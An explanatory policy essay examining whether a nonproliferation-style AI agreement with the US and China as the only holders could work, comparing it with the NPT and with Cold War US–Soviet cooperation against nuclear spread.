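# The US–China Duopoly Problem in Nonproliferation-Style AI Agreements

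## What is the two-holder problem?

In a nonproliferation-style agreement, some states (the holders) keep a dangerous capability, and others (the abstaining states) promise not to acquire it. The abstaining states usually receive inducements in return: access to the harmless uses of the technology, protection, money, or relief from the penalties they would face for refusing. Without these inducements, it is hard to persuade states to abstain.

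Nonproliferation-style AI agreements are modeled on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty lets the five states that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep nuclear weapons, and they promise not to hand them over or help anyone else make them. Every other party agrees not to acquire nuclear weapons, accepts inspections, and has a claim to the peaceful benefits of nuclear technology. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, count 191 parties. They also note the treaty's failures: India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without ever signing, and North Korea signed, left and built them too.

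Some proposals would apply the same pattern to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, which only a few developers can build. The obvious holders are the United States and China. The two-holder problem arises because they are also each other's main rival, and neither will give up frontier AI while the other has it. Before either can ask countries such as Japan or Brazil to abstain, it has to accept that its rival will keep frontier AI. The United States would be telling its allies that China's frontier AI is legitimate and that theirs would not be, while China would be endorsing an American privilege of the kind it usually denounces. Neither can easily run the regime alone, because the one left out could supply whatever the other withholds.

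### How far ahead the two are

The problem takes this form only if two states are well ahead of all others in AI. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, combines the results of many tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. The gap has ranged from four to fourteen months.

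The gap may have narrowed in 2026. NDTV reports that a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found two leading Chinese models (GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro) comparable to closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the institute's estimate was six to ten months. Either gap is short by diplomatic standards, since the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the START nuclear arms treaty on and off for nine years.

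Third place is harder to determine. At the end of May 2025, the best American model on the index was OpenAI's o3, at 146.8, and the best Chinese model was the new version of DeepSeek's R1, at 141.8. Mistral Medium 3, released that month by the French company Mistral AI, scored 134.9. The French model was about seven points behind the Chinese one, which was five points behind the American one. By December 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 154.0 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max 145.3, about nineteen and ten points ahead of Mistral Medium 3. That later comparison is unfair to France because it sets a model from May against models from the autumn.

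Measured in time, the French lag is shorter than one might expect. Mistral Medium 3, from May 2025, scored slightly above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an American model from October 2024, so it was at least half a year behind, and perhaps not much more. One French model from May 2025 is thin evidence about who is third in late 2026. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States and China both stopped, the next closest actor would probably take a couple of years to catch up. The two estimates don't necessarily conflict, because scoring well some months after the leaders is easier than reaching the frontier without them.

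The gap is wider in compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI systems. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Third states together have the remaining 18% or so, which is more than China's share but is divided among dozens of governments and companies. In Epoch AI's May 2025 comparison of AI chip clusters, China had 15% of the world's performance, and Germany, Japan and France had marginal shares.

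Other counts give different numbers, partly because they measure different things. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* puts American and Chinese technology together at 90% of global computing power. A count by control will generally favour the United States more than a count by location because, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out, large American cloud companies often build data centres in other countries. This difference matters for a nonproliferation regime because a data centre on a third state's soil adds little to that state's independence if an American company owns the chips.

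The unit matters even more for China. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project on Europe's future in AI, gives China about 11.5% of the world's AI compute in gigawatts of power, but only about 5% in H100-equivalents, which measure chips' computing performance relative to Nvidia's H100. The share is lower because Chinese hardware does less computation per watt. Europe also has about 5% in H100-equivalents, which fits poorly with the idea of a US–China duopoly.

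The 5% is probably too low, though, because it comes from ownership data that leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's total compute, and including it would raise China's share to perhaps 7 or 8%.

Third states mainly lack a record of using their chips to train frontier models. A chart by Poleg, drawn from Epoch AI's database of notable models up to August 2026, shows the United States and China accounting for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models. The database covers only a selection of models and many of its compute figures are estimates, but these limitations are unlikely to explain the pattern.

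### Is "duopoly" the right word?

The US is well ahead of China in AI hardware, although the word "duopoly", meaning a market with two sellers, suggests that the two are of roughly similar weight. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds chips equivalent to about 81,000 H100s. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that Epoch AI ranks as the world's largest. Epoch also expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory chips. US developers also spend more. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic alone spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

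The American share of new compute also seems to be growing. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter citing Epoch AI's yearly figures, puts it at 60 to 63% between 2022 and 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

The United States also leads China in model performance, but by a smaller margin. At the end of 2025, four American companies (Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) each had a model that scored above the best Chinese one on the Epoch index. The gap may be this small partly because of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that a roughly sixteenfold American advantage in training compute would by itself imply a lead of about 13 months, but that Chinese developers make up about half of that through distillation.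 This is a second-hand figure from a finance site and shouldn't carry much weight. If it is roughly right, an effective American block on distillation could about double the gap.

In other respects, third states look less peripheral. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, so even the leader depends on a third party for its supply. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's models, including the top scorer of December 2025, under both the United States and the United Kingdom. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been only about four months behind the best closed models, by Epoch AI's measure. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, including countries that could never train a model this capable themselves.

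So "an American lead with one close follower" is the more accurate description. But the two-holder problem only requires two states that can each wreck the arrangement by continuing development, even if one is ahead. China meets that condition. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Europe has a comparable amount of compute on some counts but doesn't meet the condition, or not yet, because it relies on the same hardware as the United States and Washington could restrict the supply. Europe 2031 observes that China is actively separating its hardware from the West's, which makes it the one follower that the United States probably can't stop by restricting supply.

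The US lead in data centres changes the bargain. Treating the two countries as equals would give China a status that its data centres don't yet match, but China would have to formally accept second place if the agreement reflected the actual ratio.

### Where the MIRI draft puts the two states

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers human extinction a plausible result of building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They have drafted a full treaty to prevent anyone from building it until it is safe to do so, and the treaty specifies who would be in charge.

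All parties belong to a coalition led by the United States and China. An Executive Council governs the coalition, and those two states are the council's only initial members. The council sets policy, adopts the budget, approves short-notice inspections and appoints the Director-General of a technical body that does the daily work. The council can act only by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the Director-General can tighten or loosen the technical limits at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Other states may join the council's discussions by invitation. The two members may also admit new members, but which states those would be is deliberately left open.

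The privilege applies even to mid-sized models. Under the draft, a training run that uses more than 10^22 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of computing) needs written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and either can refuse. A company in India that wanted to train such a model would need both signatures.

Scher and colleagues cite the NPT's "Board of Governors" as precedent for the council. That board actually belongs to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out the treaty's inspections. It has 35 member states and no vetoes, so it is a weak precedent for a council of two.

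But the limits also bind the two leaders. No party may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, or spend more than 10^23 FLOP on further training of an existing model. Both countries have already passed the first limit. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10^24. No party may keep a cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would cede the American technological lead, and that as of mid-2025 neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to accept it. In this design the two states are holders in an unusual sense, because all parties may keep using existing AI and the two states reserve only authority over the rules for themselves.

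The alternative, which is closer to the nuclear pattern, is for American and Chinese developers to continue while only third states stop. This would be much easier for the two governments to sign, since neither would have to halt its own companies or admit the other's inspectors to its data centres. Keeping the number of builders at two plausibly helps if the danger is that dozens of states and groups will acquire AI that helps them design biological weapons. But if the danger is a superintelligence that nobody can control, the regime exempts the two countries most likely to build one. The race between them would also continue, and the abstaining states would be giving up more with every new generation of models.

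*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) assumes a different membership. To examine when the limits in such an agreement should be relaxed, it supposes that all NATO members and China have signed a cap on training compute, while some states with "much less but non-negligible" capability remain outside. It also assumes that the United States is about seven months ahead of China, and that the great powers comply mainly because a violation would damage their reputations. Finke recommends that a party wishing to leave should give four months' notice, roughly the time of the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date, so that the others could stay ahead of an outsider who was catching up. These assumptions are reasonable for a paper about exit, but they take for granted that China would sign opposite an entire American-led alliance, and that the allies would sign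 alongside China.

Assumptions like these depend on several separate conditions. One is stability between the holders, meaning that each, having signed, would find it better to comply than to cheat or leave. Even rivals who despise each other can manage this if they can detect cheating in time and wouldn't gain too much from it. Another is mutual recognition, which is harder because each holder has to concede, publicly and to its own allies, that the other is entitled to its position. The deal also needs acceptance from third states, which had no part in it and might refuse it precisely because the two holders get along.

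## How do two AI holders differ from the five nuclear states of the Non-Proliferation Treaty?

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and the biographer of Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, wants "an AI equivalent to the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty", according to Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*. According to The Wire China, he has also argued for a US–China agreement on AI safety like the nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow. Those agreements limited what the two rivals could have, while the NPT mostly limits everyone else. An arrangement with two AI holders would have to restrain everyone else and probably the two rivals as well, and it would lack several things that made the NPT workable.

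### What the treaty requires

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), has only eleven articles, and six or seven of them contain most of the bargain.

In Article I, the five nuclear states promise not to spread nuclear weapons. They may not transfer them to "any recipient whatsoever", but the ban on helping others make them covers only states without nuclear weapons, so one of the five may assist another's weapons programme as long as it doesn't hand over a bomb. In Article II, the other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons or seek help in making them.

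Article III requires abstaining states to accept safeguards on all the fissile material in their peaceful nuclear activities. Safeguards are the accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody is diverting material from reactors to bombs. The five holders do not have to accept these inspections, but they may not export nuclear material or specialised equipment to abstaining states unless safeguards apply.

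In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and requires parties that can help others develop it to do so. Article VI commits every party, including the holders, to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament, but it sets no deadline.

Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States owe their status to one sentence in Article IX(3), which sets the cutoff of 1 January 1967. China qualified because it had tested in 1964, but India did not test until 1974. Any of the five can block an amendment to add another state, because Article VIII requires the votes of all five, as well as a majority of all parties and every state then on the IAEA's board. *The Next Fifty Years of Nuclear Proliferation* (Squassoni, 2021) introduces an essay by the political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons that raises the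 possibility of amending the treaty to bring in India.

A party can leave the treaty under Article X if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council, and explain those events. Only North Korea has done this, in 2003. Article X also called for a conference after twenty-five years to decide how long the treaty should continue, and in May 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely.

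### The 2026 Review Conference

The parties meet about every five years to review how the treaty is working. The final document needs unanimous approval, and they last adopted one in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026).

Diplomats from 130 states argued for four weeks at the 2026 NPT review conference in New York. On 22 May the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that there was no consensus on the eight-page draft and did not put it forward for adoption. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) quotes him as calling the draft's statement that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons "a very important reason" for the impasse. Anonymous diplomats said the US delegation had insisted on that statement. Iran rejected it and also objected that the draft no longer condemned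 the American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear sites.

Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, sees a deadlock over a single regional issue, as in 2015 and 2022. This slightly oversimplifies the failure, since Viet also spoke of difficulties with other parts of the text. By the last day, negotiators had dropped a call for the United States and Russia to start talks on a successor to New START, the treaty limiting their arsenals that had expired in February. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that they had also removed any mention of North Korea's nuclear programme. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation*, still found the parties divided over all three parts of the bargain: disarmament, non-proliferation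 and peaceful uses.

The NPT remains in force, and no state's obligations lapsed on 22 May, though Viet called a third failure in a row "disastrous for this regime". The treaty can go sixteen years without an agreed final document because its central rule doesn't need updating. An AI agreement couldn't go that long without consensus if its parties had to agree on new technical limits every year or every few months.

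### The two orders side by side

The comparison below assumes the version of an AI agreement in which only third states stop.

| | NPT | US–China AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Holders | Five, of which three (the United States, Britain and France) are allies | Two rivals, with every American ally among the abstaining states |
| Basis of status | One nuclear test before 1 January 1967 | A place near a frontier that keeps moving |
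| Civilian value | Modest, and largely separable from the weapon | Very large, and hard to separate from military uses |
| Who has the capability | Governments | Mostly private companies |
| What others need to get it | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Chips to train a model; only a copy of the weights and enough hardware to run one |
| Permanent Security Council seats | All five holders | Both holders, but also three abstaining states |
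| Holders' duty to limit themselves | Negotiations on disarmament under Article VI | None, unless negotiators add one |

### A cutoff for a moving frontier

The 1967 date still works because the strategic value of nuclear weapons has changed so little. The introduction to Squassoni's collection remarks on the weapons' "constancy" over 75 years. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes their strategic value as binary, because a state either has a bomb or doesn't. AI's value depends much more on how good a system is compared with everyone else's.

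In 2026, open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months, or 8 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Suppose negotiators had drawn a line at GPT-5 when it came out in August 2025 and promised that only the holders would have anything better. GPT-5 scores 150.0 on the index. In April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.6. Both scores have a margin of error of several points, so it's safer to call the models level. Either way, the line would have lasted about eight months before anyone with enough hardware could run a model that roughly matched or exceeded GPT-5. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scores 158.2.

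A limit on training compute would also become outdated. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, the leading model of early 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24. The newer model used little more than a quarter of the compute and scores 22 points higher. A limit set just below GPT-4's training compute, to keep third states from matching the best models of 2023, would have allowed them to train a far better model within three years.

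*How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would raise the four-month figure to seven or eight months. The gap also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. It isn't obviously shrinking, since Epoch's estimate a year earlier was about three months. More importantly, these estimates were all made without an agreement in place. An AI version of Article I would presumably stop Moonshot and others from publishing their best weights, and the lag would then grow, although nobody could recall the weights already in circulation.

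Negotiators could avoid measuring anything by listing the holders by name, as the MIRI draft does with the first two members of its council. But a list is harder to defend to the states left off it than a rule that at least looks general. They could instead define a holder as any state within, say, six months of the best model. That definition would stay current, but a third state could then become a holder by catching up, so the agreement would reward the effort it was meant to prevent. The NPT's cutoff removed this incentive, because no test after 1966 could make a state a recognised holder. China would also be unlikely to sign, because it would lose its status if it fell seven months behind, which is about its average lag since 2023.

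The moving frontier also makes it hard for an abstaining state to know what it is giving up. In one respect, it gives up less than a state that renounced the bomb entirely in 1970, because it renounces only the newest AI and keeps less advanced systems, which may be enough for most purposes. However, AI Frontiers allows that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting first-mover advantage. In that case, the abstaining states would turn out, years after signing, to have unknowingly given up something much more like the bomb.

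### A general-purpose technology in private hands

Article IV could offer states that forgo nuclear weapons most of what is useful in nuclear technology because making bombs requires identifiable steps that generating electricity does not. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) notes that a country can buy fuel and run it through a power reactor without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium. The United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries that aim to prevent proliferation in this way. The Bulletin overstates the case when it calls bomb-grade enrichment and reprocessing useless for peaceful purposes, since several countries have worked on recycling plutonium as reactor fuel. India also made its 1974 device with technology and material it had imported for supposedly civilian use. Still, governments can argue about where to draw the line between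 civilian and weapons work, and inspectors can monitor it.

It's hard to find such a line in AI, where the model that writes a company's software may also be good at breaking into someone else's. The most plausible equivalent of Article IV would let abstaining states use the holders' models over the internet while the weights stay in the holders' data centres. Users in Brazil could then have the best models available, but Washington or Beijing could cut them off overnight, and more of the economy would come to rely on those models over time.

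Contributors to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) think traditional arms control is poorly suited to artificial general intelligence, and instead propose an "AI cartel" to distinguish military from civilian applications. That distinction would be difficult to enforce because someone would have to check what people do with a model, which is more intrusive than accounting for uranium.

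Uranium and plutonium are also unusually easy to police. Inspectors can detect tiny traces of them, as Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) notes, and nobody can build a nuclear weapon without them. AI Frontiers describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something others can't get elsewhere, and finds no equivalent in AI. Chips come closest, but smugglers have moved them in large numbers, and the few firms that dominate the supply may not always do so.

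This probably understates how well controlling chips can limit training, since Huawei's output is still so far behind Nvidia's that "temporary" dominance could last for years. Controlling chips helps much less once a model exists. A scientist in Pakistan's nuclear programme stole enrichment know-how from a project in the Netherlands in the 1970s, but Pakistan still had to build the plants and produce the uranium. Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model straight away on hardware that is already legal to own.

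The NPT's nuclear states control their own arsenals, but private companies hold most AI capability and, as AI Frontiers points out, have commercial reasons to spread their models. OpenAI and Google, like Chinese companies, have published the weights of some models, so a ban on transfers would affect both countries' industries. The two governments would be promising restraint on behalf of companies that make money by selling access to this capability. They would also have to decide whether a lab like DeepMind, which is based in London and owned by an American company, counts as British or American.

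### Enforcement and the holders' own duties

If an abstaining state breaks the NPT, the IAEA's board can refer it to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions. All five permanent members of the council are recognised nuclear-weapon states, so no abstaining state can veto its own punishment, though a patron can still protect it. *Durable institution under fire?* (Gibbons and Herzog, 2021) describes how Russia and China have at times resisted strong action against Iran and North Korea, or failed to carry out sanctions fully.

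With only two AI holders, Britain, France and Russia would be among the states abstaining from forbidden models, but they could still veto UN Security Council resolutions. If the French company Mistral trained a forbidden model, France could block any resolution against itself. The holders would have to enforce the agreement by other means, such as withholding chips or access to their models, or win over those three governments before any others. China and the United States could also still veto action against friendly states.

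The other gap concerns Article VI, the treaty's disarmament clause. *The Nonproliferation Complex* (2013), a critique of the organisations that promote the treaty, presents disarmament as the holders' side of the deal, since other states were unlikely to forgo the bomb indefinitely if the five kept theirs. The parties made the treaty permanent in 1995 without securing disarmament. The political scientist Richard Betts later called it "a simple demand to the nuclear weapons have-nots to remain so". This is somewhat harsh, because the American and Russian arsenals are much smaller than they were in the Cold War, but none of the five has given up its weapons. Gibbons and Herzog attribute the treaty banning nuclear weapons for everyone to frustration over this. That treaty has been in force since 2021, but all five have disavowed it.

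In the MIRI draft, the two leading states would accept the same training limits as everyone else, which is a stronger duty than Article VI. An agreement that restricted only third states would have no such duty by default, and it isn't clear what disarmament would mean for a technology that the holders use throughout their economies. One alternative would be a cap on the holders' largest training runs, but that would be difficult to get. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. A vaguer promise, perhaps to admit other holders later, might still help persuade states to sign. The NPT's record suggests that such a promise can hold a treaty together for decades, although states express their resentment at the review conferences.

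### Are two privileges easier to agree on than five?

Gibbons and Herzog, drawing on older work on collective action, argue that cooperation gets harder as the number of important players grows. The NPT's history mostly fits this argument. After India's 1974 test, Washington consulted Moscow and then organised the main exporters into a group that agreed on rules for nuclear sales. In 2010, when American officials wanted to make it harder for a state to build up civilian nuclear technology and then leave the treaty, China and Russia didn't support them and the proposal failed. But Gibbons and Herzog don't think having two great powers was enough by itself. Cooperation became possible once each superpower had an arsenal that could survive a first strike and saw little to gain from more nuclear states.

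The hardest questions also required agreement from fewer than five states. The Quincy Institute observes that Washington and Moscow agreed on most of the limits on nuclear arsenals between themselves, while China and the other nuclear powers usually stayed out and kept smaller forces. The three smaller holders gave up little for their status, and the superpowers gave up little by granting it. The United States and China could likewise admit Britain and France as minor AI holders, but every additional holder is another place from which model weights can leak.

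Keeping the number of holders at two also has a drawback, because it excludes more of the states that are already capable. The NPT's definition included every state that had tested a bomb by the cutoff, so none of them had to give up the bomb to join. Under a two-holder AI agreement, France would have to restrain a company that already trains advanced models, rather than agree not to start training them.

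The lack of a third AI holder to mediate matters less than one might expect, because countries that aren't holders can mediate. Germany, which has no nuclear weapons, helped the five nuclear states negotiate the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, and a Vietnamese diplomat tried to broker a text in 2026. The more important difference is that a US–China agreement couldn't function if either country stayed out, whereas the NPT functioned without China and France until they joined in 1992.

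Still, the NPT was mainly the work of two superpowers. The American and Soviet delegations drafted its language in private and regularly rejected nonaligned states' proposals. A Brazilian diplomat quoted by Gibbons and Herzog said that, in his view, the negotiating committee in Geneva had held "no negotiations" on the treaty. Yet when the UN General Assembly voted on the text in 1968, only Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia opposed it, according to the roll-call published by the IAEA. By the end of 1970, 57 states had joined.

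A treaty that two rivals write for everyone else can attract wide support. The 21 abstentions in 1968 are less encouraging, since they included France, which already had the bomb, and India, which tested one six years later. Washington and Moscow had also defined nuclear-weapon states in a way that gave Britain, France and China the same status as themselves, even though France and China did not want to join the treaty. A US–China agreement that reserved frontier AI for those two countries would not offer the next most capable states equal status.

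## Did Washington and Moscow work together to keep other states from the bomb?

Washington and Moscow worked together on and off from the mid-1960s until the late 2010s, and they directed much of the pressure at their own friends. But Moscow turned down the first American approach, and both governments later tolerated new nuclear programmes in countries they needed for other purposes.

### A refusal, then a treaty

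In July 1963 President Kennedy sent the diplomat Averell Harriman to Moscow to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Kennedy also told him to find out what the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, thought of China's nuclear programme, and whether he would act against it or at least accept American action. Khrushchev played down the danger and wouldn't take up the subject. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson (2001) reconstruct the episode from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*. The documents show Kennedy's instructions more clearly than what Harriman said to Khrushchev, so it isn't certain that Moscow ever refused a definite plan.

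In September 1964 the White House raised the matter again with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who treated a Chinese bomb as something they would have to accept. China tested one three weeks later. Moscow had stopped helping the Chinese programme in 1959, so it clearly had misgivings. But joining the United States against another communist state would have been a much bigger step than withholding help.

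The two governments had more success with a treaty. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell 2023), a study for the American research organisation CNA, follows the talks from spring 1962. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, opened by demanding that both German states be free of nuclear weapons. He also opposed the Multilateral Force, an American plan for a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries, because West Germans would serve on it. In February 1964 the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that Germany was a particular Soviet worry, and Rusk replied that the main American worry was China. A general ban on new nuclear states could address both. By August, American officials feared that a Chinese test would push several other countries towards the bomb.

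The two sides reached their understanding in late 1966. Washington gave up its plan for a NATO nuclear fleet, and Moscow stopped objecting to the existing arrangement for nuclear weapons in allied countries. Under that arrangement, the United States kept custody of the weapons, and the allies would use them if the Soviet Union invaded. West Germany would therefore not own nuclear weapons, alone or jointly. The negotiators wrote this into a draft of Article I that hardly changed before states signed the NPT in 1968.

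Washington lost little by giving up the proposed NATO fleet. Kennedy had privately decided the fleet was a burden, Johnson came to agree after the 1964 election, and the allies were unsure about most of the details. McDonnell doubts that the fleet would have added much to NATO's military strength. West Germany, which had its own objections to the treaty, lost more. McDonnell calls the NPT "a conspiracy of sorts", in which the superpowers made their own weapons legitimate while denying the bomb to others, especially their allies.

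### The suppliers' group and the South African test site

After India's 1974 nuclear test, Washington organised a group of exporting states, with Soviet participation, that is now called the Nuclear Suppliers Group. *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (Verdier 2008) lists its members in 1975 as the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and Canada. France was still outside the NPT, but its exports mattered too much to leave it out.

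The NPT left a loophole that let a country that hadn't joined import nuclear material if it opened only the plant that used it to inspectors. According to Verdier, the superpowers closed the loophole by demanding inspections of all the buyer's nuclear facilities. They could insist on this because they had a near-monopoly on nuclear fuel until 1977, so a buyer who disliked the American terms could only go to Moscow, where the terms were the same. The superpowers competed for some nuclear customers, but not by relaxing this requirement.

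In August 1977 the Soviet government told Washington that Soviet satellites had found what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari desert. American intelligence confirmed the site existed. Moscow publicised the discovery but had little influence over South Africa's government. The United States, Britain, France and West Germany had more, and all four pressed it not to test. On 23 August President Carter announced that South Africa had promised not to conduct a test.

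Washington and Moscow acted quickly despite their rivalry, and this probably prevented an open test. But South Africa continued its programme and built six bombs in secret. It then dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991.

### Why one superpower couldn't do it alone

*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) offers the most developed theory of this cooperation. It uses a game-theoretic model to work out what two superpowers and the states that might build a bomb would each do, given what they expect the others to do. *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald 2017) collects four scholars' reviews of the theory and of related work. As Julia Macdonald explains there, most states in the theory would rather go without the bomb than live in a world full of nuclear states. A few want the bomb whatever the wider consequences.

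Suppose Washington tries to stop one of those few by cutting off its reactor fuel and loans. If Moscow supplies both instead, the country can still get its bomb, and the Soviet Union gains a client at American expense. Expecting this, Washington may not try. Enforcement therefore needs both superpowers, because if both cut the country off, neither can exploit the other's effort and they share the burden. Coe and Vaynman call this cooperation "collusion" because the superpowers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted at the expense of particular states.

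Enforcement also takes so much effort that even two superpowers couldn't coerce dozens of countries at once. Most states have to comply willingly, and they are more likely to do so if they expect someone to stop their rivals from arming. In 1963, for example, Sweden's prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the Americans that his country could build nuclear weapons quickly and easily. He said he had no wish to, but that it would depend on whether West Germany got them. So by keeping the bomb from West Germany, the superpowers also helped to keep it from Sweden, with little extra effort.

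Coe and Vaynman's theory combines two familiar accounts of the NPT, one that sees it as a grand bargain that states join willingly and another that sees it as a cartel that the strong impose on the weak. They argue that the bargain keeps the number of holdouts small and the cartel deals with those that remain. Without the cartel, states that had joined willingly would begin to doubt that their rivals would stay unarmed.

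The theory also has to explain why the superpowers waited. Coe and Vaynman think that the two could have pushed for a treaty as early as the 1950s, but that each then saw advantages in helping chosen clients towards the bomb. France and China became much harder to manage as they acquired nuclear weapons, which convinced the superpowers that a nuclear-armed ally was more trouble than it was worth.

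Coe and Vaynman tested the theory against data they assembled on how the superpowers reacted when states stayed out of the NPT or broke it, and found that the reactions fit their predictions. They also document how both superpowers pressed reluctant states to accept the treaty, responded to suspicious nuclear activity and withheld support from states that wanted the bomb. These reactions alone aren't enough to fully distinguish collusion from two governments opposing the same programmes for separate reasons. The private understanding of 1966 and the warning of 1977 are better evidence of collusion, because in both cases one superpower acted in a way that made sense only if it expected the other to respond.

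The theory that Washington and Moscow worked together implies that the nonproliferation regime has substantially reduced proliferation, which earlier studies had not found. This is hard to check because nobody can observe how many states would have built bombs without the regime. More than thirty states have explored building nuclear weapons, and nine have them today. Some of the others would surely have given up anyway, because of the cost or because an ally protected them.

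### Rewards for some states, threats for others

Verdier sets aside relations between the superpowers, treats all the states that hold the bomb as a single player with one budget, and asks how that player should spend it.

In his model, pairs of neighbouring rivals decide whether to join a treaty. A state that arms while its rival doesn't gains influence worth *z*, and the rival loses the same amount. Building the weapons costs *c*. The holders offer a reward *a* for joining and threaten a penalty *d* for staying out. A state will join and comply rather than refuse only if

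*a* ≥ *z* − *c* − *d*.

So the holders have to offer a larger reward where the local rivalry is fierce, and can offer a smaller one if refusing is painful. They also have to discourage cheating by states that have joined. If *q* is the chance that a cheat escapes detection, and *s* is the punishment if caught, then in this game *a* + *s* must be at least (*z* − *c*)/(1 − *q*). When inspectors miss half of all cheats, the reward and the punishment together have to be twice as large as with perfect inspection.

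A treaty that offers every state the same terms is expensive because those terms have to satisfy the most reluctant member. Suppose that eight states would each join for a reward of 1, a ninth for 4 and a tenth for 9. Giving all ten the same reward would cost 90. A treaty that gives each member 1, with a side payment of 3 to the ninth state, would bring in nine states for 12. The holders may then prefer to leave the tenth out and punish it. Separate deals take time and effort to negotiate, so they are worth making only with states that the treaty alone won't attract.

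In Verdier's account, Mexico, Peru and Senegal joined early because the treaty's terms were enough for them. States with more reason to want a bomb got separate treatment, mostly from the superpower they already depended on. The American nuclear umbrella covered NATO allies, and the Soviet one covered Eastern Europe. When South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could separate plutonium, Washington threatened to stop supplying fuel and equipment for a reactor under construction, and promised to keep its troops in the country. South Korea gave up the plant. Something similar happened in Taiwan in 1975 and 1976. Neither the treaty's terms nor private offers were enough for Israel, India and Pakistan.

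Verdier also links the end of Soviet protection to faster nuclear programmes in North Korea, Iraq and Iran. This is plausible for North Korea but less so for Iran, which was never a Soviet client. Even so, rewards that keep a state from arming have to continue for as long as it might want to arm.

For AI, this division of labour would be uneven. Britain, France, Japan and South Korea are all American allies, so the United States would have to do most of the paying and threatening. China would benefit from their restraint with fairly little effort or expense. Moscow benefited similarly from West Germany's restraint in the 1960s, but it also had an expensive bloc of its own to maintain.

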